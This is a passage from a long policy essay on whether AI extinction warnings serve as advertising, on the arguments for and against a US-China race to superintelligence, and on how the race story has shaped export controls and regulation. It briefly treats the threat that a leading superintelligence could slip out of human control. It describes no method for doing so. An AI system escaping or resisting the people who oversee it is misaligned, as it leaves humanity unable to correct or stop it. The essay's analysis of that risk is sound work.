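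The companies' behavior only partly supports the charge that the extinction warnings were advertising. The labs signed a warning that required nothing of them and resisted giving Britain their model weights, which suggests that the warnings didn't bind them much. But if talk of extinction were such good publicity, Meta would have had reason to join in, since it was investing as heavily as almost any rival. Instead, its leaders didn't sign the statement, and its chief AI scientist ridiculed the fear. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the idea that the labs wanted safety rules as protection from competitors.

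Critics add that the warnings draw attention from present harms, although survey experiments have not consistently found this in ordinary readers. AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating AGI as the only subject. Government support for work on present harms and on extreme risks mostly rose and fell together from 2023 to 2025. Bletchley's agenda was narrow, but Sunak gave his institute the job of studying bias and misinformation as well as extreme risks, and Biden's order covered both. British officials dropped the work on bias in 2025, when talk of extinction was out of favor.

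### People with nothing to sell

Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell and want less AI development, which is the simplest reply to the charge that their warnings are advertising. Bengio and Hinton are academics. The March letter called for a halt to the most valuable work in the industry. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed its statement.

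This reply addresses motives, but AI Now's complaint is also about effects. Even a sincere warning can attract people to the technology it describes, as happened when warnings about AGI helped DeepMind and OpenAI find founders and money. That effect was probably much weaker by 2023, because ChatGPT had reached about 100 million users within two months of its release and had already drawn investors' attention.

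Jaan Tallinn's case shows how hard it can be to sort people by their interests. He co-founded FLI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and signed the letter asking labs like Anthropic to pause. A ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 could have given Anthropic time to catch up with OpenAI, and some people suspected Musk of wanting the same for his new company. But the letter also asked labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, which would have constrained the companies that were behind as well as the leader.

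## The case for racing to superintelligence and the replies to it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He thought humanity might destroy itself with superintelligence or lose control of it, and he concluded that the United States had to build it first. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The fund gave him a reason to promote his forecast, but his argument has to be judged on its merits. Several critics of racing respond to him by name.

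### From vast stakes to staying ahead

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, begins by arguing that a small lead in superintelligence could be decisive in war. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army, then the world's fourth-largest, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. He thinks the leading country could even find an enemy's submarines and destroy its nuclear weapons before they were launched.

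Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with this power and obedient robot police would not have to fear a coup or uprising and might never lose control. He therefore believes that the survival of freedom depends on America beating China to superintelligence. He expects China to catch up by building power plants faster than America and stealing American algorithms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner sees the danger of losing control of AI as another reason to want a lead, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to work on safety, while one only two months ahead could not. He calls an early safety treaty "fanciful", because a government that broke it could win a decisive advantage within months. He argues that the nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. He would offer China a deal only once America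 was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects an indefinite pause in *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and calls the dangers "manageable". The case for racing depends heavily on that claim, because if neither six months nor two years of extra work can make superintelligence safe, a lead only determines which country causes the disaster.

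Dario Amodei gave similar advice that October, but he started from hope. According to Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, his *Machines of Loving Grace* imagines AI packing a century of scientific progress into about a decade and perhaps securing the long-term dominance of Western democracies. Amodei saw no guarantee that AI would favour democracy by itself, so he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead by growing quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would pressure rivals with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until those remaining were better off joining than competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies as dominant as they were when the Cold War ended.

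Amodei's strategy pairs a promise to share benefits with a threat of domination, and the two work against each other. In the race models, the promise lowers enmity while the threat raises it, and a Chinese official who doubts the promise would see only the threat. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security, and Current Affairs mocks Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Amodei has never played down the danger, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not be mature enough to use it.

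### Four premises

Neither man can get from vast stakes to racing without further assumptions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Rivals are racing to AGI, or will.

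Racing here means letting the goal of reaching superintelligence first drive a country's main decisions about advanced AI. A government can fund research and want a lead without racing in this sense.

The first premise, that AGI is close, has held up best. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and Rendall and colleagues report that many now expect this within a decade. Critics of racing mostly accept the premise, and if AGI is close, they have more reason to worry because there is less time to make it safe.

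### Whether a lead would be decisive

The second premise requires that a country get far enough ahead and that its lead overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead could overcome them. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker could never rehearse a strike on all of a rival's nuclear forces, and that the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its systems off networks. Aschenbrenner can reply that a superintelligence might find methods no human has thought of. Rendall and colleagues compare the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

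Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first, even if Fearon is right and the deterrent was never in danger. Claims that AGI will bring total dominance can therefore do harm even if they are false.

Getting far enough ahead may also be hard. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a scale of AI capability on which a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The runner-up only has to stay close to the leader, and can do so by stealing from it. On a five-level scale of security, they put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would reliably stop a determined operation by a powerful state.

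Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that knowledge about AI spreads even without spies. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. A country that speeds up its AI development may therefore speed up its rival's too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy.

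Critics also object that the race has no end point. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but military AI keeps improving and the runner-up can keep competing. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into lasting submission. Aschenbrenner's plan does have an end point of this kind, since he wants America to use its lead to enforce rules on everyone else, a step that politicians who promise to win the race rarely mention.

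The best reply to the point about leaks is that if each AI system helps to build the next, a small lead could grow before anything leaked. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson doubted this, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would become bottlenecks. Later that year Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of such a cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI might get around the bottlenecks by finding more efficient ways to train its successors, and that those gains might continue even if adding chips and data brought diminishing returns.

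If AI doubled the speed of research, a six-month lead would represent as much progress as a one-year lead did before, which supports Aschenbrenner's case for racing. But Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves, unless the gains grow exponentially. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast improvement makes it more likely that people lose control of the leading system, in which case no country would have the advantage.

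### Who would hold the power, and who is racing

Supporters of the third premise have a serious worry that superintelligence could let dictators rule without soldiers and police who might disobey. Every dictatorship so far has depended on them. Aschenbrenner makes a modest case for democracy. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants a world that can discover and correct its mistakes.

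An American victory might not preserve freedom. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a weapon strong enough to dominate China would also let the few people who controlled it dominate the United States. A race would make this more likely, since officials would have to build the system quickly, secretly and without public debate. A supporter of racing can answer that a democracy is still less likely to abuse the power than a one-party state. That is plausible, but winning would then only reduce the risk of tyranny, and people should accept less danger of extinction for that than they would for a guarantee of freedom.

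The fourth premise is partly a prediction. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he did not claim that the Chinese Communist Party was already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no country was racing. Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to test because his advice could make it come true. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this complaint, drawing on the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears argued that governments failed to remove threats to humanity in the twentieth century because they came to see those threats as matters of national defence.

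### Reasons to go faster

Some arguments for building AGI quickly would apply even without a rival. One is that AGI could cure diseases, so people would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million people now alive, on average, which is more than AI could save by preventing every death that year. If it cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save about 8 million, and the delay could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. The argument depends on how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody knows.

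Another argument for racing is that researchers learn to control advanced AI by studying it, and may need its help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this. They reply that if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each system before a new one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use to a lab that can't risk stopping when a model fails one. And making a computer program faster doesn't speed up lawmaking or negotiations between governments, at least not to the same degree.

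The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for speed because she thinks the dangerous time is the period before AGI, when no government knows what its rivals have or intend. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. If AGI arrived sooner, and in view of everyone, the uncertain period would be shorter. Governments could then use AGI to simulate a crisis and see how a blockade or a threat might look to the other side.

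Kreps is right that ignorance is dangerous, as the missile gap showed. But satellite photographs ended that scare, which building missiles faster would not have done. Her argument also assumes that governments can see one another's test results and roughly how much computing power each project uses. She admits that a state may be at a disadvantage if it reveals this information and its rival doesn't, and countries in a race have a strong reason to hide it. Her essay is best read as a case for openness, which would be valuable whether AI development is fast or slow.

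Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection, thinks competition is already making companies careless. Around 2023, labs sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. He grants that better testing procedures explain some of the change.

### Two games

Supporters of racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write it with these payoffs for a country A, and its rival faces the same choice:

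| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does its rival, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would have its best chance to win by racing.

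Now suppose that the winner may lose control of what it builds. Winning alone becomes less attractive than a world in which nobody races, and a close race becomes worse still:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

This is an assurance game. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing. Restraint is better when p is above one half. At 70%, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, while at 30% they are worth 1.2 and 1.6. Two countries with identical fears could both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.

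Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the first game into their own assurance game by changing one payoff at a time. *The Manhattan Trap* also has a version of the assurance game. A should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is higher than the figure in the last column.

| Version | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Hold back above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
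| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Winning alone also brings less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Cooperation also brings more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Making a joint race more dangerous does not encourage restraint. Reducing the prize for winning alone until it is only as good as mutual restraint is not enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing then stops being the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than restraint, and the two tie only if the rival is certain to hold back. Restraint becomes sensible only when a government prefers mutual restraint to victory. A warning that a race would be terrible for everyone therefore leaves the dilemma in place if each government would still be happy to win alone. To change their incentives, the warning has to persuade governments that the winner would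 be in danger too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care about the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, so the percentages are only illustrations. Aschenbrenner could also dispute the order. If a country with a comfortable lead can manage the dangers, it should prefer victory to mutual restraint, as in the first table. His objection to treaties applies even in the second table, because if cheating is easy, p is low and A should race despite preferring mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 partly because they expect cooperation to reduce the dangers, which Aschenbrenner doubts.

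### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing because a rival who believes superintelligence would give a decisive advantage has reason to attack the project before it finishes. They see three ways to avoid an attack: the rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rival might expect to win the race itself. If the rival doesn't understand, they say, there is no race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centers. And a rival that expects to win must be very close, which leaves no time for safety.

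Espionage worsens the leader's dilemma. The leader gains little if a rival can keep up by stealing its work, but preventing the theft gives the rival a stronger reason to use force.

One gap in this argument is that a government might race because its rival doesn't yet understand the stakes, hoping to finish before it does. Aschenbrenner's talk of China waking up suggests that opportunity as well as a threat. The plan is coherent but would be a gamble, since the huge construction it requires might alert the rival. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that war would come easily, since leaders may not take superintelligence seriously and neither nuclear power would lightly bomb the other for running computers. They think an attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI is rapidly improving itself.

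Katzke and Futerman admit that a state can choose to race even when racing might kill everyone. In their example, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds it first, an outcome it considers just as bad. It goes ahead because 10% is less than 20%. If starting the project also brought a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of going ahead would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. Holding back would also be safer if an agreement cut China's chance to 5%.

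Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is practical. It would not need perfect inspection, because each side wants to comply as long as the other probably does. It would cover only superintelligence, which they expect to be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI and not yet part of the economy. They borrow that test from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that weapons are easiest to control when they look different from civilian goods. But Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian forms are often identical. Companies also pursue superintelligence with the same models they sell to customers, so it may be hard to separate from ordinary AI.

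Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also fail. If data centers became secure against hackers, states could sabotage them only with missiles, and a government might launch a strike over a project that didn't exist.

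Rendall and colleagues group these dangers as a triple risk. A country that races could lose, start a war, or win and then lose control of its superintelligence. They object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would neither strike first nor refuse the deal, and that Washington would use its lead for safety. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also propose that a country that discovers how to control AI give the method away, which it could do on its own. This would make the country itself safer, since a rival's runaway superintelligence would threaten everyone. The United States did something similar during the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

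### If nobody can win

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice. There are riches on the far bank, and everyone could reach them by walking carefully. Someone who runs may get there first, or may break the ice under everyone, including themselves. In a true arms race, a country is safer with more weapons than its rival, but on the ice the best response to someone else running may still be to walk.

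Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. The answer can depend on how much the country values a safe victory by its rival. In a made-up example, a lone racer would build superintelligence safely 80% of the time, while two competing racers would be safe only 50% of the time and equally likely to win. If the country values its own safe victory at 1, the rival's at 0.6 and extinction at 0, its expected value is 0.48 if it stays out and 0.4 if it joins, so it should stay out. If it values the rival's safe victory at only 0.2, those figures become 0.16 and 0.3, so it should join. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to describe officials who might think this way.

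In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Grace and argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, winning the race is no better than losing or tying, and even hatred of a rival can't justify racing. Most warnings from inside the labs are weaker. Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10%, which still leaves a large chance that the winner survives and prospers, and therefore a motive to race.

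If only one government is convinced of certain doom, it gains nothing by racing. But it can't save itself by stopping either, because its rival still believes the payoffs in the first table and keeps racing. The rival may even speed up once its competitor stops. Roussel and colleagues' model of "Subversion" describes a milder case, in which a frightened leader pauses and a less frightened follower tries to overtake.

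A government convinced that superintelligence meant certain doom could try to persuade its rival. Pausing its own development would show sincerity better than a speech, because a government that didn't believe its own warning would be giving up a prize it wanted. The rival might still conclude that the government was sincere but mistaken, and force would then start to look reasonable to the government that had paused. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing a ban should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Katzke and Futerman expect that mutual fear would make such strikes unnecessary, but in this case the rival wouldn't share the fear. If only Washington believed that doom was certain, the United States would no longer have a reason to race, but it could go to war to stop its rival.

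## The story of an AI race between the United States and China

The case for racing to superintelligence depends on the claim that China is racing too, or soon will be. Many people in Washington treat this claim as fact. *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, argues that American technology companies promoted it to win policies they wanted, and that it is misleading about China's plans.

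The journalist Liu based much of the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* on the study. Hashim edits Transformer, so the magazine was publicising its own editor's research. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the research groups that the article treats as influential. The article discloses both connections.

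Liu follows the story from 2017 onward using advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions, defence contracts, officials' career histories and interviews with specialists on China. Such evidence can show that a company cited China when it asked for something, but it rarely shows that the request would have failed without the argument.

### Who used the story, and for what

In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. The American defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded in a sponsored magazine article that the United States faced a contest at least as important as the space race. The story of a race therefore began with a real Chinese ambition, which was partly a response to a Western achievement. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Two professors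 who advised the Chinese government said that his defeat made a deep impression on its politicians.

American companies and advisers then cited China in support of very different requests. These examples come from Transformer:

| Year | Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars from the government |
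| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | America would fall behind Chinese competitors | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt | Its progress "should concern all Americans" | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| 2024 | A campaign paid for by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | It would take the lead in AI | The defeat of a California safety bill |
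| 2025 | OpenAI | More than 30 mentions in one submission | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Nvidia, which makes AI chips | America wins by sharing its technology | Freedom to sell chips abroad, including to China |

Most of these requests would make sense to someone who had never heard of AGI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done.

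Defence companies had the most direct interest in the story of a race. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These figures do not show that the warnings caused the growth in spending. The military would probably have bought more AI anyway, because the technology was improving quickly and Russia had invaded Ukraine.

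AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms-race story benefits American AI companies by bringing them the patronage of their own government and perhaps others. But politicians with no shares in AI companies have told the story too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes President Joe Biden's farewell address, in which he asked for safeguards and insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. It also reports that Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, agreed at a 2025 hearing that America had to beat China.

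### Export controls and the fear of a Chinese AGI

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls are the best-documented case of ideas about AGI influencing how a government treats a rival. According to a WIRED investigation cited by Transformer, several people behind the controls had worked together at CSET, the Georgetown research center, or in the White House science office. They were Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers in the White House.

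According to the Cairo Review, officials and researchers in 2021 and 2022 first wanted to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI. They then focused on China in particular, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or gain some unspecified advantage by reaching AGI first. Critics of existential-risk rhetoric predict this kind of shift from a general worry about a dangerous technology to a worry about one country.

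The government gave other reasons in public. The Commerce Department said that China was using advanced chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Officials could support the controls for these reasons without expecting AGI. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and Liu reports that key members of the administration became much more concerned about AGI only after that. Fear of a Chinese AGI therefore explains the tighter rules of the next two years better than the original decision.

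Buchanan's account supports this reading. In a March 2025 interview, after leaving the White House, he said AGI would bring great economic, military and intelligence capabilities and that American security depended on staying ahead. He was describing a fear of losing power to China, which someone can have without believing that AI might kill everyone. People who worried about extinction helped spread the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but an official could adopt that idea without sharing that worry.

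The controls aimed to slow China, which affects safety differently from speeding up American development. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its follower's enmity. If the enmity is 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But if the controls also double the follower's enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety falls back to 0.25. Whether export controls make AI safer therefore depends partly on how much China resents them, which supporters of the controls seldom discuss.

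*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that U.S. chip controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But according to Phenomenal World (2025), the restrictions are at least as likely to have encouraged innovation in China as to have held it back. The controls would have forced Chinese companies to find other chips even if no American official had ever mentioned AGI.

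### The same story without AGI

President Donald Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That same day, DeepSeek released R1, a model that could reason through problems step by step. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that R1 proved the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to cancel an order that "hamstrung" American companies. Trump had been promising to cancel the order for more than a year, so R1 can't have caused the decision, but it gave his officials a better argument for it.

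Democrats were alarmed as well. Within days the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling R1 the "Sputnik moment" for AI (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The comparison supports both sides of the argument, because the Soviet satellite was a real achievement, as R1 was, but Americans drew false conclusions from it about how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

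Several of Trump's officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Progress in 2026 has made that judgment look premature. If nobody is about to build AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China. Sacks defined the race differently, saying America would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning its chips, models and software.

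This definition reversed the policy on chips. Biden's officials had restricted chip exports to win the race, whereas Trump's wanted to sell chips for the same purpose. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided", while Anthropic wanted them tightened. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was still asking for tighter controls in July 2026, arguing that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap by training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. Each company's idea of winning fits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that want them.

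The Trump administration eventually allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. A government that believed a few months' lead in AGI would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

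The Trump administration set out its approach in July 2025 in the AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers, wider government use of AI and more exports of American technology. It also discouraged US states from regulating AI. The plan promised that victory would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing", which resembles the promises made for AGI, but its argument did not depend on building AGI. It also kept some safety work, including research on how models reach their answers and government tests of whether advanced models could help people make weapons.

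The comparison between the two administrations goes against part of the critics' claim. Officials who took AGI seriously put pressure on China but also required American developers to report their safety tests. Those who doubted that AGI was near cancelled that requirement and still spoke of a race. Rivalry with China and hope of economic growth were therefore enough to cause haste, even without a belief that AGI was imminent.

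Talk of AGI may still have an effect. The two presidents differed in party, donors and views of regulation, and they faced different AI models, so its effect is hard to isolate. Biden's administration also acted to speed up AI at home, and in his last week in office he ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. The evidence suggests that beliefs about AGI mostly influenced what kind of race each government thought it was in, while each government's general attitude to business decided how much it regulated.

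### From talk to policy

In 2017, Altman made the earliest attempt in this history to raise money with a story about Chinese AGI. The New Yorker reported that he told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The pitch seems to have failed, and OpenAI got its first billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in 2019.

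Seven years later an official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made a similar proposal. Its November 2024 report asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. It recommended long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for AI supplies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He later became a senior official in Trump's State Department.

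No such crash program followed in the next year. In November 2025 Trump launched a "Genesis Mission", which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it was meant to speed up scientific research at the national laboratories with AI. The commission's phrase had become common in politics even though the government had not adopted its main proposal. By then private companies were spending far more on AI than the commission could have expected from Congress, which made a government project less necessary.

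Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, by paying for a website that urged Californians to tell their representatives the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his stated reason was that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them. Industry pressure may have influenced him without his saying so. But a year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If fear of China had been the main reason for the veto, he would probably have rejected that law too.

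The campaign then became national. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran advertisements saying that America was in a race with China. Its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead". That August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China gain "global AI superiority". In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and his order said that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race against adversaries. This language was almost the same as the campaign's. But the companies also had money, access and allies in the White House, so the argument about China may have served mainly to justify what officials already wanted to do.

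Trump linked the race to a safety measure most directly in May 2026, when he postponed an order that would have used AI to strengthen the defences of government networks and set up a voluntary system for officials to see new models before release. He called off the May 21 signing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to ["get in the way of that lead"], as PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation from people familiar with the plans, who said that several chief executives could not attend.

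Twelve days later he signed an order after all. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that companies can decline and that the government can't block a release.

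Trump gave his reason on the day and with little prompting, so the episode is good evidence of what he was thinking. There is little evidence here that the fear of falling behind had a large effect, since the order was delayed by less than two weeks and neither version would have required anyone to do anything. That fear may have mattered more earlier, when officials chose to make the system voluntary. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September Trump was still playing down the need for checks on AI because he did not want to give up America's edge.

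### What China is trying to do

China's main plan for AI gives little support to the idea of a race to AGI. The government published the plan, called the AI+ Initiative, in August 2025, a month after the American Action Plan. It covers industries from farming to health care, and aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer notes that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. An article from China's top economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

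China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu considers this wording cautious because it doesn't commit the government to a particular method. The Chinese term for AGI translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may be thinking of a tool for many industries rather than a machine that outperforms humanity. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, had already told officials in 2023 to attach importance to general AI and to guard against its risks.

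Plans can hide intentions, so it is useful to check them against spending. Liu points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would need. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet shows the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. A state AGI project would be hard to hide completely, although the Soviet Union hid a very large biological weapons program from people who were looking for one.

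Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion that the lab Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap, because Zhipu is far from China's richest AI company. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. That is still only about $18 billion a year, while the largest American technology companies together spend hundreds of billions.

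Statements by the heads of Chinese labs are closer to what Americans fear. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu described it as a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, cite a news report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Zhu Songchun, who leads a government-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argue for a different approach because they think a true AGI would have to act in the physical world through a body.

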